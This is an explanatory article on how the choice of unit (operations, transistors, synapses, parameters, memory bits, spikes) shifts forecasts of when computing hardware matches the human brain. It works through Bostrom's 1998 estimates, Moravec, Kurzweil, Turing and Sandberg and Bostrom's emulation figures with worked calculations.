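# How the choice of unit affects forecasts of when computers match the human brain

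## How a brain-equivalence date is calculated

To calculate a brain-equivalence date, forecasters estimate how much computing the human brain does, then extrapolate the growth of computing power to find the year when a machine will do as much. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind, and researchers who try to date human-level artificial intelligence still use the brain as a yardstick. Computing power is easier to measure than progress towards intelligence, and it has grown at a fairly steady rate for decades.

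The method gives a date for hardware parity, which is when a machine can perform as many operations per second as the forecaster thinks the brain's work requires. The machine would still need software, and Carlsmith (2020) points out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the right software may be very hard to create.

Estimates vary widely even for hardware alone. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, took several estimates of the brain's computation and calculated the cost of that much computing. The results ranged from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. Most of that range comes from disagreement over what to count in a brain, and in how much detail.

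### Neurons, synapses and operations

The brain holds roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its end into many branches, each of which meets another cell at a narrow junction called a synapse. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect varies between synapses and changes with the past activity of both cells.

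Computing power is usually measured in operations per second. Carlsmith defines an operation as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer can carry out and that the analyst treats as basic. The most common choice is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second.

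A forecaster has to decide how many operations a spike arriving at a synapse counts as, because it is not itself an addition or a multiplication, or else compare brains and computers by another measure, such as watts. This choice sets the unit of comparison and yields the requirement, R, which is the amount of computation a machine needs to match the brain.

The numbers are very large, so forecasters write them as powers of ten (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros) and plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis is a tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude. On an ordinary axis tall enough to include the computers of 2026, those of the 1990s would be indistinguishable from zero. A logarithmic axis shows both and turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. The forecaster draws that line through past machines, draws a horizontal line at R, and finds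 the year where they cross.

### The formula

Finding the crossing takes one line of algebra. Suppose a machine does C₀ operations per second in year T₀, and computing grows tenfold every D years. In year t the equivalent machine will do C₀ × 10^((t − T₀)/D) operations per second. Setting this equal to R and solving for the year gives

T = T₀ + D · log₁₀(R / C₀)

The logarithm gives the gap between today's machine and the brain in orders of magnitude. If matching the brain takes 1,000 times the capacity of today's machine, the gap is three orders of magnitude. If capacity grows tenfold every four years (D = 4 years), the wait is twelve years. Forecasters more often quote a doubling time. Multiplying it by 3.32, the number of doublings in a tenfold increase, gives D. A doubling time of 12 months gives a D of 3.3 years, and one of 18 months gives 5.0 years.

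Changing the unit changes R, and each factor of ten in R moves the date by D years, however far off the date was. A change in the growth rate matters more when the date is further off, because D multiplies the whole remaining gap. If the tenfold time lengthens by one year, the date moves two years later for a machine two orders of magnitude short of the brain and six years later for one six orders short. Because the date depends on the logarithm of R, a twofold error in the estimate for the brain moves it by only one doubling time.

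### The other choices

The formula also requires a starting machine and a way of measuring its speed. The fastest computer on the November 2026 edition of TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflops, about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, on the High Performance Linpack benchmark. It reaches only 22 petaflops, about a hundredth of that speed, on the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark. Linpack consists of dense linear algebra, which keeps the processors busy. Conjugate Gradient moves much more data for each calculation, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. With the same estimate for the brain, a forecaster who starts from the lower score gets a date later by twice the time computers take to become ten times faster.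 Carlsmith sets this difficulty aside by assuming ample memory and communication, and warns that his estimates therefore cannot show which actual computers would suffice.

The growth rate depends just as much on what one measures. *Trends in AI* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the computation used to train leading language models is growing fivefold a year, and the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter 2.5-fold a year. The chips' performance per dollar has grown by only about 49% a year on Epoch AI's fit (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At these rates, the three quantities take 1.4, 2.5 and 5.8 years, respectively, to grow tenfold.

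Much of the difference comes from spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, found that performance doubled every nine months while the cost of the hardware doubled every year. For a fixed budget, performance therefore improved by roughly 26% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about ten years instead of two and a half. A forecaster who extends the nine-month doubling is also assuming, perhaps without noticing, that budgets will keep doubling every year, though the leading system of March 2025 already cost $7 billion.

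This is why the price class, the kind of machine or budget to extrapolate, must be stated separately. It enters the formula through C₀. A $1 million machine does roughly a thousand times as much as a $1,000 machine, so it reaches any given requirement sooner by three times D, the time a tenfold improvement takes. With D at about four years, Grace put the difference at a bit over a decade. She found that it explained why her date for human-level hardware was so much earlier than Moravec's, even though she used his estimate of the brain. Moravec used the $1,000 computer because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once they cost less than people. Grace replied that a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker on $50 an hour is worth about $1 million. A $1,000 computer equivalent to a brain would cost some 16 cents an hour if it worked a 40-hour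 week, so $1,000 is a very late threshold for profitable use.

The last step is to allow for software. A simple way is to add some years to T. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a more careful method for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. His simulation drew at random a level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a growth curve that eventually flattens. It then found the first year in which the budget would buy the required computing. It also drew random dates for scanning technology and neuroscience, and took the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation.

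Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of his scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When he used another historical data set on the price of computing, hardware's share fell to 32%. In the scenarios where scanning or neuroscience comes last, a modest change in R doesn't affect the arrival date, because powerful enough computers already exist by then. The rule of D years per factor of ten describes shifts in the date of hardware parity, and it applies to the arrival of a thinking machine only if hardware comes last.

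### Bostrom's forecast of 1998

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out nearly all of these choices in a short paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which he put at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. TOP500's *ASCI Red* page lists the leader of November 1997 at 1.338 × 10¹² on Linpack and 1.830 × 10¹² at its theoretical peak. Using either figure instead would move his dates by less than half a year.

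Bostrom projected growth using Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, and also using a faster doubling time of 12 months suggested by the latest data. Gordon Moore of Intel had written about the density of circuits on a chip, and Bostrom acknowledged that the law had become ambiguous. He chose the best experimental supercomputer in the world as his price class. A machine twice as powerful, then on order for the US government, cost $94 million.

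He gets his higher requirement by multiplying four numbers: 10¹¹ neurons, 5 × 10³ synapses per neuron, 10² signals per second along each synapse, and 5 bits per signal.

10¹¹ × (5 × 10³) × 10² × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom rounded this product down to 10¹⁷ and called the result operations per second. The product is in bits per second, so he counted one bit as one operation. Without the last factor, the answer is 5 × 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second, where a synaptic operation is one signal arriving at one synapse. This change of unit would make the date two to three and a half years earlier.

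The neuron count affects the date less. The accepted figure was a hundred billion until 2009, when a new counting method gave 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion, and Lent (2025) defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. Even using the bottom of Goriely's range would move Bostrom's date by no more than about a year.

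Moravec arrived at the lower requirement, 10¹⁴, by scaling up the computing needed to imitate the retina. Bostrom attributed the thousandfold difference to redundancy. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, so a programmer who understood a group of 1,000 neurons might replace the whole group with something that needs much less computing. He regarded 10¹⁷, which assumes that every neuron is simulated separately, as close to an upper limit.

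For 10¹⁴, the ratio R/C₀ is about 67, and its logarithm is 1.82. Multiplying by 3.32 years gives a wait of 6.1 years from December 1997, which ends in early 2004. The other cases work the same way.

| Requirement (operations per second) | Doubling time | Wait | Calculated date | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 12 months | 6.1 years | 2004 | 2004 |
| 10¹⁴ | 18 months | 9.1 years | 2007 | 2008 |
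| 10¹⁷ | 12 months | 16.0 years | about 2014 | 2015 |
| 10¹⁷ | 18 months | 24.0 years | about 2022 | 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 12 months | 17.3 years | 2015 | 2015 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (unrounded) | 18 months | 26.0 years | about 2024 | 2024 |

The two later dates match the formula if Bostrom calculated with the unrounded product, which he probably did. His date of 2008 is still a year later than the formula gives, perhaps because he rounded more loosely.

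Replacing the retina estimate with the synapse count moves the date by 10 years at the faster growth rate and by 15 at the slower one. Changing the growth rate moves it by 3 years at the low requirement and by 8 at the high one, or nearly 9 with the unrounded figure. Most of the twenty years between Bostrom's earliest and latest dates therefore comes from how he estimated the brain's computing power.

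In a note, he considered whether a simulation might have to track each neuron in steps of one millisecond instead of ten. This would raise the computing requirement tenfold, which he said would "merely add three to five years" to his upper dates. That is correct for a single factor of ten, since D is 3.3 or 5.0 years, but the delay is harder to dismiss when estimates differ by many factors of ten.

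The growth assumption is less certain than it appears in the table. Bostrom wrote that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years, or after about 2012, and both of his dates for the high requirement are later than that. A later paper of his, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still had supercomputers reaching the upper estimate before 2019. Starting from the 1997 machine, doubling every two years would not reach 10¹⁷ operations per second until about 2030. The earlier date makes sense if he had instead started from Blue Gene, a computer that IBM then expected to pass 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005. That starting point gives 2018, because the higher C₀ more than offsets the slower growth.

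Bostrom estimated software and access separately from hardware. He allowed up to ten years after the world's best supercomputer reached the required power for artificial intelligence researchers to get machines that powerful. He also made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them in about fifteen years, by 2012. The hardware would therefore have been ready before the neuroscience under the low requirement and after it under the high one.

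In a postscript of October 2005, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than the retina estimate. The speed of the fastest computers had doubled about every 13 months since his starting date, close to his faster assumption. Growth later slowed, and the average doubling time from ASCI Red's Linpack score in November 1997 to LineShine's in November 2026 was 17 months, near the slower of his two rates.

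Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, planned to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in fine electrical detail on a machine of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. In the same postscript, Bostrom estimated that a whole brain at that level of detail would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. With this higher requirement and Blue Gene/L as the starting machine, the formula gives dates from about 2022 to 2030. But scaling the column up to his own figure of 10¹¹ neurons gives 2 × 10²⁰, ten times his estimate, which makes both dates three to five years later.

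## Counting parts: neurons, synapses, transistors and stored bits

The simplest way to compare computers with the brain is to count components, which requires no theory of what a neuron's spike computes. A forecaster takes the brain's roughly 10¹¹ neurons, or its 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and estimates when a machine will have as many parts.

The part to count in a computer has changed with the technology. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, glass devices that switch a current on and off. That was one tube for every five or six million neurons in a human brain. Transistors do the same job in silicon, and a single chip can now hold more of them than a brain has neurons. NVIDIA says its Rubin processor, an AI chip from 2026, has 336 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon.

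### Moore's law and Masayoshi Son's forecast

Moore's law made the transistor a tempting unit, and manufacturers publish transistor counts, so anyone can plot the trend and extend it. As Bostrom recounts, Moore noted in 1965 that circuit density was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years. Intel's 4004, the first microprocessor on a single chip, had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Transistor counts doubled 27 times in the 55 years from the 4004 to Rubin, or almost exactly once every two years, which gives a tenfold time (D) of 6.7 years.

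In June 2010, Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, told shareholders that the human cerebrum has about 30 billion cells and that the number of transistors on a chip would pass that figure in 2018. In SoftBank's published version of the speech, he adds that he had done the same calculation 20 years earlier and got the same answer. He justified the comparison by arguing that transistors and brain cells are both either on or off. Fortune (2017) reported that he repeated the date at a trade show in February 2017 and gave it as his reason for buying the chip designer ARM for $32 billion. He also expected computers with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years.

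For processors, Son's forecast date was about a year too early. AMD's Epyc server processor of 2017 had 19.2 billion transistors spread over several pieces of silicon, and Amazon's Graviton2 reached 30 billion in 2019. If memory counts too, chips passed his number before 2018. NVIDIA's Tesla P100 of 2016 had 15 billion transistors in the processor and about 150 billion including the attached memory.

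Son's figure of 30 billion for the brain was low. Inverse compared it with the usual estimate of 86 billion neurons and reported that Son wasn't worried about the exact number. The error makes little difference to the date, since going from 30 to 86 billion takes one and a half more doublings, or three years. Apple's M1 Ultra, which joins two chips, reached 114 billion transistors in 2022.

Son forecast the transistor count well. But chips gained no new ability when they passed 30 billion transistors, and the count was no reason to expect one. A transistor is a switch with one controlling input, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses, each with its own strength. Counting one transistor as equal to one neuron therefore heavily favors the machine.

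### Synapses instead of neurons

Synapses are a more natural choice for anyone interested in learning, because experience changes their strength. They also outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If transistor counts keep growing at their historical pace, counting synapses instead of neurons delays the forecast date by 20 to 27 years. Starting from Rubin, a single processor would have 10¹⁴ transistors in about 2043 and 10¹⁵ in about 2049.

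A larger machine has already reached that level. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a cabinet that holds 72 Rubin chips and 36 other processors. NVIDIA says it has 220 trillion transistors in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). No single processor has more transistors than Cerebras' WSE-3 Turbo, which covers most of a silicon wafer and has 4 trillion, according to the company's *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* (2026).

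| Machine | Parts | Against 10¹¹ neurons | Against 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC (1945) | 18,000 tubes | 5.6 million times fewer | 5.6 to 56 billion times fewer |
| Intel 4004 (1971) | 2,250 transistors | 44 million times fewer | 44 to 440 billion times fewer |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 336 billion transistors | 3.4 times as many | 300 to 3,000 times fewer |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (2026) | 4 trillion transistors | 40 times as many | 25 to 250 times fewer |
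| Vera Rubin NVL72 (2026) | 220 trillion transistors | 2,200 times as many | between 2.2 times as many and 4.5 times fewer |

The cabinet's total depends heavily on memory. Its 72 Rubin processors together have only 24 trillion transistors. Each processor comes with up to 288 gigabytes of memory, or 20.7 terabytes for the cabinet. This kind of memory uses one transistor per bit, so it would account for about 166 trillion transistors, three quarters of the total.

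Counting memory cells as synapses has some basis, since both hold a value that affects later signals, but a cell holds only one bit. A synaptic strength recorded to eight bits would need eight cells, plus other circuits to use the value. Counting eight transistors per synapse instead of one makes the date for any given machine six years later.

### A stock is not a rate

How much computing a system does in a given time depends on how fast its parts work as well as how many it has. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a few times a second.

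Rubin has 300 to 3,000 times fewer transistors than the brain has synapses. If all its transistors switched a billion times a second, the chip would have 3.4 × 10²⁰ switching events a second. If each synapse received one signal a second, the brain would have 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events a second, which is 340,000 to 3.4 million times fewer. Counting events instead of parts therefore shifts the comparison by nine orders of magnitude in the chip's favor, equivalent to 60 years of growth in transistor counts.

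Counting switching events, as Moravec did in an early estimate, can give very early dates, matching the brain with chips that could not do anything like its work. Intel's 8086 of 1978 had 29,000 transistors and ran at 5 million cycles a second. If every transistor switched once per cycle, that would be 1.5 × 10¹¹ events a second, compared with 10¹¹ for a brain whose 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second. But most transistors don't switch in any given cycle. If only one in a hundred does, chips pass the brain's total in about 1989, with Intel's 80486, which had 1.2 million transistors and ran at 25 million cycles a second.

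But one switching event does very little. Rubin's top speed is 50 petaflops, or 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, on numbers only four bits long. That works out to one operation for roughly every 6,700 possible switching events. A spike, by contrast, can act on thousands of synapses at once.

For a long time, forecasters could ignore the difference between density and speed because smaller transistors were also faster. Bostrom observed in 1998 that density and speed had been highly correlated, but he thought computing power might later grow by means other than shrinking transistors. He proposed restating Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

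Transistor density kept rising after the mid-2000s, but clock speed largely stopped rising with it. Engineers had been lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, which limited the heat from faster switching. By the mid-2000s they could lower it little further, and faster chips became too hot. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had 112 million transistors and ran at more than 3 billion cycles a second. The WSE-3 Turbo has about 36,000 times as many transistors but, according to Gear Live, runs at about 2.8 billion cycles a second. Most of the added transistors in modern chips go into extra processing units and memory, which speed up a program only if it can use them in parallel.

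Speed can also rise without an increase in transistor count. The WSE-3 Turbo has the same 4 trillion transistors as the WSE-3, but Cerebras doubled the clock speed. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists the resulting increase as 125 to 250 petaflops. Design also affects speed per transistor. Cerebras says the Turbo has 19 times as many transistors as NVIDIA's B300 but 56 times its computing speed. A forecaster who takes D from transistor counts and applies it to speed would miss the gains from both clock speed and design.

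### Synapses and the parameters of neural networks

The parameters of artificial neural networks are a closer match for synapses. A parameter is an adjustable number, usually a weight that sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another, and training alters parameters much as experience alters synapses. The language model Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the largest open model in the world when it was released in July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The brain has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters.

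Even so, Kimi K3 performed close to the leading closed models, which can do a good deal of skilled human work. The count alone doesn't show whether such work needs fewer adjustable connections than a brain has, or whether one parameter does the job of many synapses.

There is some reason to think that a parameter does more than a synapse. A synapse handles only the signals that reach it, while a computer can apply the same parameter to every word of a text, then to another user's text a moment later. However, Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, so most of its parameters are unused at any given step. Developers can also choose to build a smaller model and train it for longer, which makes parameter counts less suitable for extrapolation than transistor counts.

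### Memory as the unit

The mathematician Alan Turing used storage as the unit in one of the first dated forecasts of machine intelligence. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play the imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected the average interrogator to have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

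In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing reported that estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the lower values and thought that people used only a small fraction of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest probably holding visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game satisfactorily, at least against a blind opponent. This was a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain and half the 2 × 10⁹ binary digits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

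Turing thought 10⁷ binary digits of storage was already practicable, and he saw no need for faster machines because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. He considered programming the main problem, and he didn't base his date of 2000 on a hardware trend. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years might finish the job. If they worked every day, they would produce 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, which matches his storage figure. As a quicker method, he suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

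By 2000, computers had the billion bits of storage that Turing predicted, but no program could play the imitation game to his standard. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, which the Cray-2 supercomputer exceeded in 1985 and ordinary desktop computers reached around 2000.

Later estimates of human memory differ even more than those he cited. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list about a dozen in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what emulating a brain would require. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann estimated 10²⁰ bits by assuming that the brain stores every impulse it receives over a lifetime. Sixty years is about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, so his total implies that about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits arrive every second.

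The psychologist Thomas Landauer instead used memory experiments to estimate how much people can later show they have retained. In 1986 he put this at about 2 bits for each waking second, giving 1.5 × 10⁹ bits in total, or about 10⁹ after allowing for forgetting. The larger total corresponds to roughly 36 years of 16-hour days. A full lifetime might double it, but von Neumann's figure, which counts all incoming information, would still be eleven orders of magnitude higher. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the amount of computer memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years. At that rate, the gap between the two estimates corresponds to 53 years of growth.

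Counting bits per synapse gives results in between. Sandberg and Bostrom cite theoretical models of associative memory that store slightly under 1 bit per synapse, a fit to one type of neuron in the cerebellum that gives 0.25 bits, and geometrical arguments for 3 to 5 bits. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the total is between 2.5 × 10¹³ and 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, a range that shifts the forecast date by 11 years. They also list a 2003 estimate of 10⁸⁴³² bits, based on the relations between neurons, which they note far exceeds the physical limit on how much information matter can hold.

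A working copy of a brain needs more memory than these figures suggest, because the computer must also record which neurons each synapse connects, information the brain holds in its physical wiring. For a network of spiking neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per synapse, four for the connection and four for the synapse's changing state. They calculate when $1 million would buy enough memory at each level of detail.

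| What the copy keeps track of | Items stored | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 50 | already possible in 2008 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 2019 |
| Small molecules used in metabolism | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 2029 |
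| Proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10⁷ | 2034 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ | 2038 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 10⁹ | 2043 |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2069 |

A budget of $1 billion brings each date forward by 14.4 years. The level of detail matters much more, since the dates for simulating spiking neurons and individual molecules are 50 years apart. Sandberg and Bostrom call their counts debatable but don't think exact numbers are necessary, because another factor of ten adds only about five years.

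The growth assumption turned out to be too optimistic. The 2019 date implies a price of about 12 cents a gigabyte, but memory modules still sold for around $4 a gigabyte that year. At that price, the 8,000 terabytes would have cost about $30 million. Even if prices had fallen at the originally assumed rate from then on, they would have taken about seven more years to reach 12 cents.

Memory requirements are also a poor guide to how hard a system is to run. Models of spiking neurons need almost as much storage as detailed electrical models, but the electrical models take far more computing. In 1998, Bostrom concluded that speed would be the bottleneck. He assumed that each synapse needs about one byte of memory and handles about a hundred signals a second. Computers had historically had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a machine fast enough to simulate the neurons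 would have more than enough memory.

Memory capacity and speed have improved at different rates, as they have in processors. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, the time needed to fetch an item from memory fell tenfold every 18.9 years, about a quarter as fast as capacity per dollar grew. As memory grows, a computer takes longer to update all of it. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that brain emulations may therefore need many small processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones.

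## Counting events: spikes and synaptic operations

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power, according to Sandberg and Bostrom, is to multiply the number of its parts by how much each one does per second. The standard version is

R = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per event

The first two factors give the number of synapses. The firing rate, in spikes per second (hertz, or Hz), gives the number of signals each synapse receives per second. The last factor is the number of machine operations equivalent to one signal. Many forecasters set it to one without saying so, which gives an answer in synaptic operations per second.

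The computer scientist Ralph Merkle suggested counting synaptic operations because he thought that neither instructions nor floating-point operations suited the brain. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), he multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about 10 impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ synaptic operations per second. Kurzweil got a similar figure from different numbers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

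10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶

The table adds three more estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, by Freitas (1996), Malickas (1996) and Dix (2005). Malickas gave ranges, so the table shows both ends.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Total synapses | Signals per second at each | Product per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ |
| Malickas, low end | 10¹¹ | 100 | 10¹³ | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
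| Merkle | not given | not given | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ |
| Dix | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Malickas, high end | 10¹¹ | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |

Estimates of total synapses multiplied by firing rate differ by four orders of magnitude, which shifts the forecast by 20 years if computing power doubles every 18 months. Half of that gap comes from the number of synapses and half from the firing rate, since each varies a hundredfold. The neuron count matters less because the number of synapses per neuron can offset it. Dix assumes a tenth as many neurons as Kurzweil but ten times as many synapses per neuron, so their synapse totals are the same.

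The agreement around 10¹⁶ is partly luck, because Merkle assumes ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil but a twentieth of the firing rate. Merkle's synapse count with Kurzweil's rate would give 2 × 10¹⁷, and Kurzweil's count with Merkle's rate would give 10¹⁵. At the same rate of growth, computers would reach those two figures 11 years apart. Bostrom's 10¹⁷ came from a similar product, with an extra factor of five for the bits in each signal.

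### How often neurons fire

Kurzweil's 200 is closer to a maximum than an average. He later explained that a neuron and its synapses take about five milliseconds to reset after a spike, which allows at most 200 spikes a second. Dix's 100 Hz is also a cycle rate. Such figures make sense for a program that updates every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a signal has arrived. Another estimate in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, by Fiala (2007), explicitly updates 10¹⁴ synapses every ten milliseconds, or 10¹⁶ updates a second, regardless of brain activity. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives makes far fewer updates, and their number depends on the average firing rate.

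Measured average firing rates are far below 100 Hz. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for the rat cortex assumed a mean of 4 Hz, according to the review *Synapses*. Firing rates in the rodent recordings cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* range from 0.15 to 16 Hz, with means of 1.5 to 4 Hz. Even these means may be too high. Researchers using electrodes usually detect neurons by their spikes, so they tend to miss the ones that rarely fire, as Shoham, O'Connor and Segev argued in *How Silent Is the Brain* (2006).

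Peter Lennie avoided this problem in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) by working from the human cortex's energy supply. He estimated that one spike, with its effects on other cells, uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, a figure quoted in *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*. If each spike uses that much energy, the cortex's supply could sustain an average firing rate of only about 0.16 Hz, or one spike per neuron every six seconds.

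Lennie's result depends on an estimate of the energy each spike uses, which later measurements have revised. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that spikes use much less energy than the older energy budgets predicted, which would allow more spikes for the same energy supply. But those budgets may also have underestimated the energy needed to recycle chemicals at the synapse, which would allow fewer. An average near 1 Hz, between Lennie's figure and the rodent means, is a reasonable round number.

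At 1 Hz, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses handle the same number of signals a second, so the table's "total synapses" column also shows what each estimate would be at that rate. Kurzweil's and Dix's fall to 10¹⁴ and Merkle's to 10¹⁵, and the full set of estimates then spans two orders of magnitude instead of four. Kurzweil's falls 200-fold, which would bring a forecast forward by 11 years with an 18-month doubling time. A range of 0.16 to 4 Hz gives 1.6 × 10¹³ to 4 × 10¹⁵ signals a second.

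These rates come from the cortex, but most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. The most common type of neuron there receives only about four inputs. Multiplying the average firing rate by the average number of synapses per neuron assumes that neurons with few synapses fire as often as neurons with thousands, and nobody has shown this for the whole brain.

### Spikes or arrivals

A forecaster who counts spikes instead of synaptic operations gets a much smaller number. At 1 Hz, 10¹¹ neurons produce 10¹¹ spikes a second. But each spike travels down every branch of the axon and reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the same activity produces 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it takes 15 to 20 years to grow by that factor.

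Spikes and synaptic operations are easy to confuse. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey lists an estimate by Seitz of 2 × 10¹² "synaptic operations" a second, based on at least 50 billion neurons firing at 40 Hz. The figure seems to be a count of spikes, since it is the product of just those two numbers. Seitz's memory estimate, at eight bits per synapse, implies at least 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. At 40 Hz, these would receive 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, which is 10,000 times the listed figure and the same as Kurzweil's estimate.

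Counting spikes makes sense for measuring how much information leaves a neuron, because every branch of the axon carries the same message. Counting spike arrivals at synapses is better for measuring the work a computer has to do, because each synapse has its own strength. The program must look up that strength for each arrival and add it to the receiving neuron's total, much as an artificial neural network does with its weights.

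Even a count of the spikes that reach synapses may be too high, because synapses in the cortex often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Counting only the releases would give a lower number.

### Whether a neuron does more than add

Counting each arrival as one operation assumes that a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a model of this kind in 1943, and most artificial neural networks still use units descended from it. But in real neurons, inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can strengthen each other, and dendrites can produce spikes of their own.

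Gidon and colleagues (2020) found dendritic spikes in human cortical neurons that were strongest at a certain level of input and weaker above it. In principle, this lets one neuron respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which a single unit that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot do.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. They fed random patterns of input to a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the rat cortex and recorded its output millisecond by millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the output from the input. A good match required a network of five to eight layers. Much of the neuron's complexity came from NMDA receptors, which respond to voltage as well as to chemical signals. When the researchers removed these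 receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

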